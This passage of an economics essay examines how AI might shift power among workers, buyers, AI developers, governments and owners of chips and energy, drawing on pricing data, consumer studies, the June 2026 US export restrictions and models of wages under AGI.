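Companies were centralising decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. The shops still had managers, but their job was to carry out the plan. Hayek's argument is about who should decide, so people could keep their jobs even if it no longer held. Centralising decisions does make workers easier to replace, though, since a manager who follows instructions has less to bargain with than one who knows things her employer doesn't.

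Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several things that could keep decisions local, such as rare cases with little data, unusual tastes, and skills that depend on touch or on reading a face. They expect these human advantages to shrink as AI improves. Communication delays could also keep decisions local, but a machine on the spot could make those decisions instead of a person. For example, a rover on Mars has to act on its own because radio signals take minutes to reach it.

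### Whether buyers prefer human work

Knowing what other people will enjoy might seem especially hard for AI. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, tested this with real money and more than 1,600 computer games. People designed some of the games by sending an AI coding agent three rounds of instructions and trying out the results. An AI designed others by sending the same agent a single set of instructions, with no chance to try the game. Players then said how much they would pay to play the new game for at least a minute instead of a plain version, under rules that rewarded honest answers.

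In the first study, with 296 people, players offered an average of $0.47 for games designed by the AI and $0.37 for games designed by people. The gap was 0.31 standard deviations, even though the players were also the designers and should have known their own tastes. Designers who worked in creative industries had expected to beat the AI by 17 cents. They did better than the other designers, but their games still fell 0.16 standard deviations short of the AI's.

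Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether players would pay extra for a human designer. They told some players whether a human or an AI had designed each game and left others to guess. Across the studies, players who didn't know the designer valued the AI's games 6.8 cents more than the human-designed ones, and players who did know valued them 6.0 cents more. The 0.8-cent gap between the groups could easily be chance. Players who had to guess couldn't tell the AI's games from the human-designed ones, so their valuations didn't reflect knowledge of the designer.

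These results count against the idea that people will always pay for a human touch, but the "human" games had very little of it. An AI wrote the code for all of them, and people played each for about a minute. Buyers may care more about human involvement in a portrait, a novel or nursing care.

Studies of art do find such a preference, at least in people's opinions. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants liked the same painting less, and judged it less beautiful, profound and valuable, when it was labelled as AI-made. Other researchers have found similar effects for music and for the credibility of news headlines. Columbia Business School describes experiments with 28 images, half by artists such as Gauguin and Warhol and half by AI in similar styles. Participants generally couldn't tell which were which, even when they felt sure they could. The school concludes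 that human artists may be able to keep their prices if they clearly distinguish their work from AI's.

In a survey in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for creative work made by a person, but they did not have to spend any money. Conlon and Schwardmann's players had to use real money, and they paid no premium. The two studies also covered different goods, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the use of real money and how much from the difference between a painting and a one-minute game.

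Alex Imas, an economist who co-wrote *Organizing Intelligence*, is optimistic about this kind of demand. In *Someday we will all be artists*, he argues that when people buy art, the human who made it is central to what they are buying. As machines take over other work, he expects most people to end up in jobs that we would now call art or craft.

### AI music on Deezer

Music streaming offers evidence from a real market. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that the French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically from bots that play tracks to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, AI tracks make up less than half of one per cent of real listeners' streams.

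Uploads of AI-generated songs to Deezer rose from 10,000 a day in early 2025 to 75,000 in April 2026, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reported no matching sustained rise in listening. So making a lot of music cheaply doesn't by itself create an audience for it.

Most listeners have had little chance to choose or reject AI music. Deezer labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. In *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), Deezer gives this as the reason for their small share of streams. That share also isn't directly comparable with the AI tracks' share of uploads, which covers only new music, while streams cover everything people play, including songs that are decades old. A fairer comparison would be between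 AI tracks and new songs by people, under the same rules for recommending them.

People do listen to some AI music on services that don't limit its visibility. According to Deezer (2026), nearly half of the users who move to it from another service have at least one AI track in their playlists. The Star reported that AI bands were drawing millions of streams on Spotify and that listeners weren't told how the music was made. In a survey of 9,000 people that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human one.

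In the same survey, 80% of respondents still wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 45% of streaming users wanted to filter it out. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has an interest in publicising these results. By the end of 2026, it plans to add a switch that lets users remove AI music from searches. Spotify has begun labelling artists that are AI personas, and Fortune (2026) reports that Spotify won't recommend their songs unless listeners ask for them. Demand for human music may therefore depend partly on labels and on what the platforms choose to promote.

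Live music doesn't have this problem, since the audience can see who is performing. A record 159 million people went to Live Nation concerts in 2025. Fortune (2026) takes this as a sign that spending moves towards human experiences as machine-made work becomes cheap. But attendance can rise for many other reasons, and because one singer can fill a stadium, larger audiences don't necessarily create work for many more performers. Imas's prediction would require people to spend enough on human work to support far more performers, teachers and craftspeople than they pay today.

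## The case that competition would make AI cheap and replaceable

The third view is that people could rely on AI the way they rely on millers for flour. Most people would be in trouble if nobody milled flour for them, but they don't fear the miller, because one who doubled the price would lose them to another. This view is compatible with machines doing nearly all the work and buyers refusing to pay extra for work done by people. It only assumes that several developers will sell AI of about the same quality.

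### What a rival does to the price

Suppose a contract check by the leading model is worth $100 to a customer. A rival model makes a few more mistakes, so its check is worth $90 to her, and each check costs the rival developer $5 to run. If the rival charges $5, she comes out $85 ahead by choosing it. To win her business, the leading developer has to leave her at least as well off, so it can charge at most $15 for a check she values at $100.

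If the leading developer has no rival, the most it could charge depends on her next best option, which may be a person. If a lawyer's check is worth $80 to her and costs $60, hiring the lawyer would leave her $20 ahead, so the developer could charge up to $80 for a check worth $100 to her. If no person could do the work, it could charge up to $100.

The further the rival falls behind, the less it protects her:

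| Value of the rival's check | Most the leader can charge if she could hire the lawyer | Most the leader can charge if no person can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | $15 | $15 |
| $70 | $35 | $35 |
| $40 | $65 | $65 |
| $25 | $80 | $80 |
| $10 | $80 | $95 |
| No rival | $80 | $100 |

Once the rival's check is worth less than $25, the lawyer is the better fallback and the rival no longer affects the price.

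How much the leader can charge depends on the dollar gap between its model's value and its rival's, which can widen as tasks become more valuable even if the rival stays 10% worse. On a task worth $1 million, the leader can charge about $100,000 if its rival is 10% worse. Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, reported that mid-tier models deliver 90% of flagship capability at a sixth of the cost. That resembles the first row of the table, but 90% of the capability may not be worth 90% of the money, since a contract check that misses the one important clause may be worth nothing.

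The example also assumes that the rival has enough chips to serve everyone who wants to switch. If its data centres are full, the leader's customers cannot switch and the leader can charge more.

AI can also be cheap but hard to do without. If the customer pays the leading developer $12 a check, losing that developer would cost her only $3 more per check, but losing all AI developers would send her back to the lawyer and cost her $68 more per check.

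### Why rivals might keep up

In May 2025 the investor Mary Meeker argued that large language models look like a commodity business, where buyers don't much care whose product they get. According to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), she thought the leading models were rapidly converging in ability and that any competitor with enough money could quickly copy an innovation.

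Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, explain why a few companies might not come to dominate AI as they did search engines and social networks. People join a social network because their friends use it, but a chatbot is hardly more useful when other people use it too. Search engines learn from their users' clicks, but developers find it harder to use conversations to improve their models. A newcomer can also undercut a developer that charges for AI, whereas it can't undercut search engines and social networks because they are free. The business customers the economists surveyed tended to use several AI providers at once, probably because they had been locked in to a supplier before. The economists warn that competition could weaken if AI products come to depend more on data that only one company has. Three of the four have advised technology firms, including Microsoft,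 on antitrust issues in AI.

If customers could easily switch between AI suppliers, they would benefit, but the suppliers' investors would do badly. Smith (2025), in *The AI bust scenario that no one is talking about*, describes a future in which AI works and businesses adopt it quickly, but the companies that make the models capture little of the value. He calls this the Airline Scenario because airlines provide an extremely useful service but make very little money from it.

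The economist Brad DeLong thinks this is the most likely of Smith's scenarios for a bust. In his repost of *The AI Bust Scenario That No One Is Talking About*, he adds that Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft each have a profitable business, such as search or office software, that someone else's AI could take over. He expects them to give away good-enough AI to prevent that, much as Microsoft gave away a web browser to defeat Netscape.

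In *This is why we can't have nice things*, the blogger Benn Stancil doubts that AI developers will become as hard to challenge as the big cloud computing companies, though he used to expect it. He argues that a rival in cloud computing would need hundreds of data centres, which nobody can build in secret, while a model is a file that a company can develop quietly and publish overnight. Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers (distillation), which costs much less than starting from scratch. Stancil compares a leading model to a big-budget film that earns a fortune for about a month and then moves to the bargain shelf.

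He suggests that developers might respond by making their products hard to leave, with confusing prices and software that takes weeks to set up. One reader replied that the film studios that survived stopped relying on single releases and bought franchises and distribution. If developers did the same, a customer could become tied to one of them even though its model was no better than others.

For now, some large customers switch AI providers. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's discounts drew the software companies Replit and Rippling away from Anthropic. In June, the entrepreneur Matt Rogers told Axios that the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models was "existential" (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026).

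### How far prices have fallen

AI of any given ability has become much cheaper. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, once estimated that the price of reaching a particular test score was falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives a more cautious figure of very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year and warns against relying on the older estimate, partly because developers may have tuned their models to the tests.

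Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to solve the same share. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only threefold in those eight months, which is a rate of about fivefold a year. If the cost fell tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later. But small, cheap models tend to do better on tests than in other work, so the price of reliable work has probably fallen more slowly.

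A customer who always buys the best model might save much less. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that from 2020 to early 2026, prices halved about every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, while flagship prices showed almost no trend. But Du sorts models largely by price, and a flagship costs more than $5 per million input tokens. Once the price of a given ability drops below that, models offering it no longer count as flagships, which makes flagship prices look steadier than they are. Du's example of falling mid-range prices starts with GPT-4, which cost $30 per million input tokens when it was the best model available.

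The price premium for a new AI ability can fall suddenly. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early reasoning model, which worked through a problem before answering. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, for $0.55. Du concludes that o1's price had reflected market power rather than cost, though that follows only if DeepSeek wasn't selling at a loss. But R1 didn't end the premium on reasoning models, which in the next quarter again cost 23 times as much as other models in Du's data.

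AI prices don't always fall. In May 2026 the investor Tomasz Tunguz reported that Google's prices were rising and that OpenAI's flagship model had become more expensive again after earlier cuts. In *The Unsustainable Subsidy* (2026), he argued that companies cut prices when they have plenty of cash and want customers, and raise them when cash is tight. He thought all three leading developers had reached the second stage.

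A price war began that summer. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) tracks the two companies' prices from late June to the end of September. On 22 September, they released cheaper models within hours of each other (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). In November, Anthropic priced its new flagship 20% below OpenAI's (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*).

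| Date in 2026 | Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $5 | $30 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, after a cut | $4 | $20 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | $10 | $50 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | $10 | $50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | $4 | $20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | $2 | $10 |
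| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | $8 | $40 |

The price of Anthropic's flagship fell by only a fifth, but the price of getting flagship-quality output fell much faster. Woolf finds GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than four weeks earlier at five times the price. He thinks Opus 5.5 is better than Fable 5.1, which was three weeks older and cost two and a half times as much.

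The table leaves out some price cuts. Fable 5.1 had the same headline price as Fable 5, but Anthropic charged 75% less for rereading earlier parts of a conversation. Coding agents use most of their tokens for rereading, so Woolf estimates that this made the model 70% to 75% cheaper to use. At the cheap end of the market, OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July. Woolf notes that without that cut, Luna would have looked like worse value than DeepSeek's V4 Pro in OpenAI's own comparison.

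A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per task. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, compares Fable 5.2 with Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, but at its maximum effort setting it averaged $12.82 per task for a nearly identical score.

### Who would pay for training

The main objection is that prices this low could drive out the competitors that produced them. If the price of AI falls to the cost of running it, developers earn nothing towards the cost of training it.

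Suppose each developer in the contract example spends $1 billion on training and then sells 100 million checks. To recover the training cost, it has to earn $10 per check on top of its running cost. If the leader's model also costs $5 per check to run, the leader breaks even by charging $15. The rival charges $5 and loses the whole $1 billion. If the rival gives up, the leader can raise its price to $80. Other companies would want a share of that profit, but they would know that the price would fall again as soon as they entered.

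Training frontier models, the most capable of their time, is also becoming more expensive, with costs rising 3.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's (2026) estimate. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn 10% on a projected $5 trillion of infrastructure. Even Apple has chosen to use Google's models instead of paying for a frontier model of its own.

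According to a Stellar Moments summary of his February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects three or four companies to share the AI market because entering it costs so much, as in cloud computing. He also thinks AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do, which gives each company some customers who prefer its model.

Amodei compared the industry to a Cournot oligopoly. In this standard economic model, a few companies each decide how much to produce, and the price settles where customers buy all of it. Each company holds back because producing more would lower the price of everything it sells. If the products are identical and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the price is

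(a + n × c) / (n + 1),

where a is the most that any customer would pay, c is the running cost and n is the number of companies. If a is $100 and c is $5, a single company charges $52.50, three charge $28.75 and four charge $24. Twenty companies would charge about $9.50. A handful of developers could therefore sell AI for about half the monopoly price and still have money left for training.

According to SmarterX, Amodei also projected that developers would eventually use about half their compute for training and half for serving customers, with a gross margin of roughly 75% on the serving half. On those figures, a developer that spent $50 billion on each would have $200 billion in revenue. To cover its compute alone, it would need a 50% margin, which means charging customers twice the cost of serving them. SmarterX's Roetzer doubts that the 75% margin would last, partly because many customers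 could use good-enough models on older chips.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that a developer can survive a price war, at least for a while. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, reports that Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% on the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. But the company had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and it cut its flagship price again after the quarter ended.

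Anthropic can keep those promises only if sales grow enormously. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* argues that the company can cope with falling prices if use of its models grows faster than the price per token falls. This has been happening across the market. Woolf cites data from Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to many different models. Its average cost per token fell to 43% of the April level while total spending rose, so customers must have been using more than 2.3 times as many tokens as in April.

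Developers might also recover their training costs before competitors catch up. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, accepts that each model's price will fall towards zero, but thinks a company can still profit by staying ahead. Like a film studio, it would earn most of its money in the weeks after a release. Customers would pay a premium for the newest abilities and very little for last year's. The premium would have to be higher if rivals copied models faster, because a developer with a six-month lead must earn twice as much each month as one with a year's lead to recover the same costs.

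Some suppliers may not need to recover the cost of training from AI sales. Meta sells its best model, Muse Wonder, but has released a slightly older kind of product, Muse Spark Open, as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Patience notes that Meta earns nothing directly from it, and argues that open-weight models can limit other developers' prices without winning many customers. They can do this only while they are nearly as good as the best models, as in the upper rows of the contract table.

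Companies that follow may also spend far less on training than those that lead. Du estimates that DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.4 million to train and GPT-4.5 cost $340 million, and attributes the difference to a more efficient design rather than cheaper computing. GPT-4.5 was unusually expensive, so the comparison exaggerates the typical saving, but a follower with costs like DeepSeek's could recover them even with a very thin profit margin.

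If a developer went bankrupt, its creditors could sell its models to someone willing to run them for little more than the cost of the compute, just as another company can fly a failed airline's planes. Customers would then keep the AI they already had at a low price, but one fewer company would be left to train the next model.

The argument for cheap AI therefore depends on at least one good rival continuing to invest. Dubach argues in *Is AI Really Eating the World?* that if several companies had AGI, competition would drive its price down towards running cost and most of the value would go to its users. He also mentions the counterargument that one provider might get far ahead of the others. Its customers would then pay up to $80 if they could still hire the lawyer and up to $100 if they couldn't, as in the bottom row of the table.

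## The case that governments and owners of scarce inputs would hold the power

Competition between developers protects customers from high prices, but it can't help them if a government forbids every developer to serve them, or if all the developers need the same scarce chips. People who hold the fourth view accept that the public may come to depend on AI. They expect the developers to depend in turn on a state that can stop their sales, or on the owners of the chips, energy, land and data centres they need.

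### The restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for vetting the most advanced models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were good enough at hacking to qualify. The section on vetting ends by specifying that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

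A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners who defend computer networks could use it.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over what the company considered a minor flaw. The department had used export controls, a separate power that the voluntary framework did not limit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this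 the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but outsiders were sceptical of the directive too. The Stanford security expert Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research, said almost nobody in his industry saw a factual basis for the directive (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026).

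Some people suspected a grudge against Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused to allow the Pentagon all lawful uses of them, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

On 26 June, OpenAI released its new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers, all of whom the administration had approved. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company limited the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Hours later, Anthropic announced that it could restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations.

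The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also rejects harmless requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, along with computing power to test them. OpenAI opened Sol to the public on 9 July, after the administration approved it, according to Quartz (2026).

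The government kept some control over the most sensitive models. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) relays a mid-July CNBC report that both companies needed government approval for the partners in their restricted cybersecurity programmes. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this. Anthropic upgraded both models in September, putting Fable 5.1 on general sale and keeping Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

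### What buyers abroad lost

For almost three weeks, neither an engineering firm in Leeds nor one in Ohio could use Fable 5. The directive applied only to foreigners, but the Ohio firm also lost access because Anthropic couldn't tell which customers were foreign. With better identity checks, only the Leeds firm and the Ohio firm's foreign staff would have lost access.

Foreign buyers also had to wait longer than US organisations for the more powerful model, Mythos 5. Quartz reported on 9 July that it was still limited to a small number of US organisations. Foreign banks and power companies that had used it to look for flaws in their own systems went without it while some American ones had it back. OpenAI likewise listed "global partners" among those who would not have access to Sol during the preview.

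Most buyers probably lost little, because they could still buy Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous flagship, or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the Leeds firm gained $30,000 a month from using Fable 5 and would have gained $24,000 from Opus 4.8, losing Fable 5 for nineteen days cost it about $4,000. An order covering every American model would have cost the firm far more, because it would have had to rely on Chinese models, open-weight models or its own staff.

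The Leeds firm also had less chance than an American firm of getting the decision changed. An American firm can lobby Congress, where Representative Lori Trahan objected that political appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." The British government couldn't have restored access, and a British ministry that used Fable 5 would have lost it on the same evening. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, called the directive "cartoonish" and was astonished that it shut out Britain. So the claim that governments would hold the power applies to very few governments, and in June 2026 it applied only to that of the United States.

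### If one developer were years ahead

By forbidding sales, the US government made Anthropic turn away its customers within hours, even though the company publicly disagreed. But when the government wanted Anthropic to supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms, the company refused, and the government stopped buying from it.

Because other developers had good models, the government could do that without much harm to itself, and it gave up little by taking Fable 5 off the market. If instead one developer were years ahead, and the army, the tax office and most hospitals already relied on its AI, shutting it down would hurt the government as well as the developer. In Emerson's terms, each would depend on the other, and officials might accept conditions they could reject in 2026.

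A developer that far ahead might also earn more by using its AI than by selling access to it, so losing foreign customers might not matter much. The government would still have courts and police, who can seize a data centre, and officials would have more reason to use them against a company with such a lead. It is hard to say which side would win, and the events of June don't show which, because they involved a developer whose rivals were close behind.

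### The chance that a few people take control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, estimates a 23% chance of a more extreme outcome, in which fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future of humanity. Routes led by the head of an AI company account for only about 8 percentage points of this. Torges gives them a low share mainly because the company's own government could notice the company's growing power and stop it.

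The two routes he considers most likely are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI and that the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. In the second case, the company's leaders could share power, so they might end up in control more often than the 8% suggests.

Torges assumes that someone builds superintelligence this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. He counts a group as in control if it can choose civilisation's long-run direction and nobody can remove it. He leaves out futures in which power concentrates without anyone seizing it, as in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The remaining 77% therefore includes futures in which most people depend on AI companies every day but no small group rules the world.

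He acknowledges that his numbers are rough. They come from gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. For example, he puts the chance of the autocratic route at 2% to 10%, and he gets his total by adding the midpoints of such ranges. His estimates for nearly all the routes also depend on his guess that there is about a 70% chance a country could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If the right figure were 35%, his total would fall by roughly half.

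His view that heads of government are more likely than company heads to take control doesn't depend on the exact figures. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that no company earns as much as 1% of world output, while the largest economy earns nearly a quarter of it. The June restrictions also support Torges's claim that governments have the means to stop a company. They are weaker evidence that a government would see the danger in time. Fable 5 was on public sale, and officials might know much less about a model that a developer used only internally.

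### The Commanding Heights

Others besides governments could have power over developers. In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) argue that new frontier models become commodities within months, so lasting wealth will go to whoever owns the bottlenecks that intelligence must pass through to become useful. The title comes from Lenin, who defended private trade in 1922 by arguing that the state still controlled the vital branches of the economy.

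The owner of a "Height" must be able to keep taking a share of the activity that passes through it, and must become harder to dislodge as that activity grows, so a temporary shortage doesn't qualify. For example, Manidis and Roberts expect AI to create enormous demand for stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar. A company that ran the main payment network for stablecoins could take a small cut of every transaction, whichever AI model arranged it. As more people joined the network, leaving would become less practical.

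Manidis and Roberts expect the model makers to keep spending even as their returns fall. Each company's investment can be rational while the industry loses money. They also think that only the United States and China will be able to keep developing frontier models, and that both governments will control the companies without announcing nationalisation. There are signs of such control in the United States, where Altman confirmed in July that talks about a possible government equity stake were continuing.

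But the US government may also need the developers. Manidis and Roberts argue that the country's growth, household wealth and credit all depend on AI spending and share prices continuing to rise, and that Washington will prop them up if necessary. A government in that position would hesitate to close a large developer.

### Printing and railways

*The Commanding Heights* opens its case with two historical examples. Johannes Gutenberg, who introduced printing with movable type to Europe, became insolvent, and the great American railway fortunes went to men who did not build locomotives.

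Gutenberg's failure shows that an inventor can change the world without getting rich. It is less clear who held the Heights in printing, because presses spread to many towns and no single position controlled the book trade until governments created one. In England, a royal charter of 1557 largely restricted printing to members of a London guild, the Stationers' Company. This example supports the case for governments better than the case for owners of scarce inputs.

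AI may also be easier to control than printing was. Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence* contrasts the printing press, which was fairly decentralised, with AI models that run on large companies' computers and can be changed remotely. Anthropic, for example, withdrew Fable 5 from all its customers in one evening.

Railways fit the argument better, because a farmer with only one line nearby had to pay what the line's owner charged, however many companies built locomotives. On 18 November 1883, the railway companies even replaced North America's many local times with four time zones, according to a Fortune (2026) article on the power of AI companies.

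The comparison works against AI developers only if they resemble the locomotive builders, as a company that trains a model and sells copies of it does. A company that runs the model in its own data centres and charges for each use is more like a railway.

Owning the tracks didn't guarantee a profit either, and many railway companies went bankrupt after building too many lines. The newsletter Forward Future argues that such building booms ruin early winners and leave plenty of infrastructure behind, and that most of the value then goes to the owners of whatever is still scarce. If that happens with AI, data centres could become cheap.

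Heights can also disappear. Manidis and Roberts cite Warren Buffett, who kept buying newspapers until 2012 and sold them all in 2020 for less than half what he had paid. If Buffett couldn't tell that newspapers were no longer a Height, investors may struggle to identify the Heights of the AI economy.

### Chips, energy, land and data centres

In economics, "rent" is what the owner of an input receives beyond the amount needed to keep it in use. Suppose several developers have equally good models for checking contracts, and each check requires $1 of electricity and $4 of chip hire. If both inputs are plentiful, competition pushes the price of a check down to about $5.

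Now suppose there are only enough chips for a million checks a day, and customers want that many even at $60 each. The price rises to $60, but developers can't keep the extra money because they bid against each other for chips until hiring enough for one check costs $59. If electricity is the scarce input instead, customers still pay $60, but chip hire stays at $4 and the electricity for a check rises to $56.

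The owners of an input can collect this rent, but they have power over her only if there are few of them. If ten thousand firms each owned a few of the chips, together they would receive $59 from every check, but none of them could cut her off.

Chips come closest to meeting both conditions. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a competitor would need years and many billions of dollars to catch up. Chips also become outdated, so developers have to keep buying from the manufacturer. Governments can exploit this dependence, as the United States does by restricting Chinese developers' access to chips.

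Energy has many suppliers. A shortage could make power companies rich for several years, but high prices would encourage others to build solar farms and gas plants. A local utility might be able to hold up one data centre without having any power over the industry.

Nobody can make more land, so rent from land could last longest. But data centres take up little space and can go almost anywhere with power and fast internet. Sites with a grid connection and planning permission are much scarcer than land, and officials decide who gets permission. Ordinary landowners would gain most if the AI economy grew so large that power plants and factories competed with farms for space.

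Data centres require a great deal of capital, which favours companies that already have it. Fortune (2026) argues that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would keep this advantage even if models became interchangeable, because they can borrow cheaply and already earn large revenues from the data centres where they train AI.

The three companies may still face strong competition. Fortune names SpaceX as a possible competitor, along with Saudi and Abu Dhabi state funds that have cheap capital and abundant power. RBC Wealth Management's *The commoditization of AI models and compute* suggests most of the value could go to companies that use AI rather than those that sell models or rent out compute. One of its examples is the farm machinery maker Deere, whose AI-guided sprayer has cut herbicide use by nearly 60%.

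### Developers that own their inputs

A developer that owned its chips would collect the rent itself, which is $59 per check in the contract example. It could earn the same by shutting down its own model and renting the chips to a rival, so the money comes from owning chips rather than from having a good model.

The customer has less reason to care about the difference, because the same company sets her price and can refuse to serve her. She is protected from that company only if other companies have spare chips.

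Google is close to this position, since it trains leading models, designs chips and owns data centres. According to Fortune, the company has also arranged a $200 billion financing structure with Broadcom and several investment firms to pay for Anthropic's chips and data centres. Google could therefore profit from AI even when customers prefer Anthropic's models.

Developers can also try to own the software between their models and the customer. AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* argues that they may escape the low profits of a commodity business by selling software built on their models, which risks locking in business customers. A developer that succeeded would itself own a scarce input that other businesses depend on.

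The argument about scarce inputs applies best to companies that only make models. As developers acquire data centres and build software, they come to own scarce inputs themselves, though even Google needs manufacturers to make its chips and governments to let it operate.

Income from these inputs could reach many more people than those who run the companies. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all capital will grow at the same rate. Someone who owned a thousandth of the world's wealth before then would still own a thousandth afterwards, whether or not they had ever worked in AI. A retired teacher whose pension fund held shares in chip makers and utilities would share in their profits but have no say in who could use the AI. Someone without savings would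 have to live on whatever they could still earn or on state support.

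## What human work would earn if machines could do all of it

If machines could do every job, people without savings would depend on whether anyone still paid for their work and what that pay could buy. Restrepo concludes that average pay would be at least as high as before AGI if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. In an Epoch AI article, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) estimates a roughly two in three chance that within a century wages will fall too low to live on. Both assume that machines can do all human work, so their disagreement is about economics.

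### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work. The amount of each kind that gets done is

X = L + Q/α,

where L is the hours people spend on it, Q is the compute machines spend on it, and α is the compute that replaces an hour of human work. If α is 40 for bookkeeping, ten hours of human work and 400 units of compute together get 20 hours' worth of bookkeeping done. Besides AGI, he assumes that total compute keeps growing without limit.

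He then divides work into two groups, bottleneck and supplementary. To keep growing, the economy must keep doing more bottleneck work, because otherwise the price of that work would rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, advancing science and defending the country. Supplementary work can stay at the same level while everything else grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

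In the model, machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose machines did everything except run power stations, which only people did. As compute grew, factories would need more electricity, but the number of people who could generate it would stay the same. The price of electricity would rise until compute was worth more in a power station than anywhere else, and machines would start generating electricity too. People could keep working in power stations, but their work would no longer be necessary.

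Comparative advantage doesn't prevent this. When a tiny country and a huge one trade two goods, the tiny country may specialise in one, but the huge country usually has to make both because its partner can't supply enough of that one.

Pottery is different, since a growing economy can manage with the same number of potters. They keep the work as long as they cost less than the compute that would replace them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, infers from this that most jobs will survive because they aren't worth automating. Restrepo calls that only an intriguing possibility. If every kind of work turned out to be a bottleneck, machines would end up doing some of each.

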